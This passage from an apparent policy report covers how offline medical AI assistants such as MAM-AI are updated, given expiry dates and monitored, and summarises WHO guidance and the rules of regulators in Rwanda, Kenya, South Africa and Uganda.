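MAM-AI is easier to update because its guidelines are separate from its model. The searchable collection of guidelines takes up about 275 MB, compared with 3.66 GB for the model, so a programme could send out a new malaria guideline without replacing the model too. The collection has a version number and a checksum (a short code that changes if anything in the file changes) for each document, so a supervisor can confirm which guidelines a phone contains.

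When the programme adds a new guideline, it should also remove the old one. Otherwise the search may return both, and MAM-AI has no rule for choosing between them. The model may also have learned the old treatment in training. After each update, the programme should repeat the test questions that the change affects, and keep the previous version of the system in case the new one does worse.

An expiry date would help with phones that supervisors cannot reach. After a year without an update, for example, the app could stop giving treatment advice and show only danger signs and guideline pages marked with their dates. This would protect patients from outdated doses, but the most remote clinics would lose advice first, so the expiry date should allow for delays in supervisors' visits.

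Monitoring requires a record of the model's answers. HelpMum's assistant synchronised its records when the test phone reconnected. Where there is never a signal, a supervisor could copy encrypted records during a visit and give a random sample to clinicians. Without either method, the ministry will probably hear only about mistakes that a nurse recognised and reported. Brey and colleagues want specific staff to be responsible for watching for errors and changes in a model's answers.

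### WHO guidance and African regulators

WHO's guidance to governments has no legal force of its own. Its main text on this kind of model, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), covers models that can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, WHO asks governments to regulate these models in health care whatever their level of risk, and to provide public computing power and data. CGTN Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* reports two warnings relevant to choosing a model: poorer health systems may be unable to afford the best ones, and health workers may overlook errors because they trust the machine.

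Rwanda FDA, the country's medicines regulator, has detailed rules in its *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025), which took effect on 11 December 2025. They apply to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, and cover both fixed models and those that continue to learn. A developer needs approval, including ethical clearance and insurance for the participants, to run a clinical trial, and separate authorisation to market the product. Once the product is authorised, the guidelines provide for reports of harm and checks on whether the model's performance is changing. Even a fixed model can get worse in practice, for example if a malaria drug stops working in the district.

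Kenya's rules were less settled in the first half of 2026. In April, The Star (2026) reported that the Pharmacy and Poisons Board had published a guideline requiring makers of medical software to prove that it is safe and accurate before selling it. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called the text a draft. In May, *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the board was still drafting rules for AI, with the strictest requirements for tools that help to diagnose or treat patients. The board had earlier decided that AI Consult was outside its scope, so the Nairobi trial did not need its permission. A similar tool might need permission under the new rules.

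Under the guideline, developers should train their models on Kenyan data, store the data they collect in Kenya and continue monitoring after release, according to The Star. The storage rule favours phones, local servers and Kenyan data centres over a foreign cloud, while the monitoring rule is hardest for an offline system to meet. Kenya also has a committee of nine outside experts who assess devices and help correct those already in use, according to Ireri and Omondi (2026), in *Regulatory Updates*. The committee could oversee a recall only if the developer knew where every copy was.

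Other countries are at earlier stages. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, set out its expectations in *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), but had not yet begun to register medical devices of any kind. In Uganda, Aletheia's developers plan to apply to the National Drug Authority after their larger clinical study.

An offline model stays the same until someone replaces it, which is an advantage for a regulator because the clinic can use exactly the version that passed the test. A clinic that uses a cloud model should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of its withdrawal, so that the programme has time to test the replacement.
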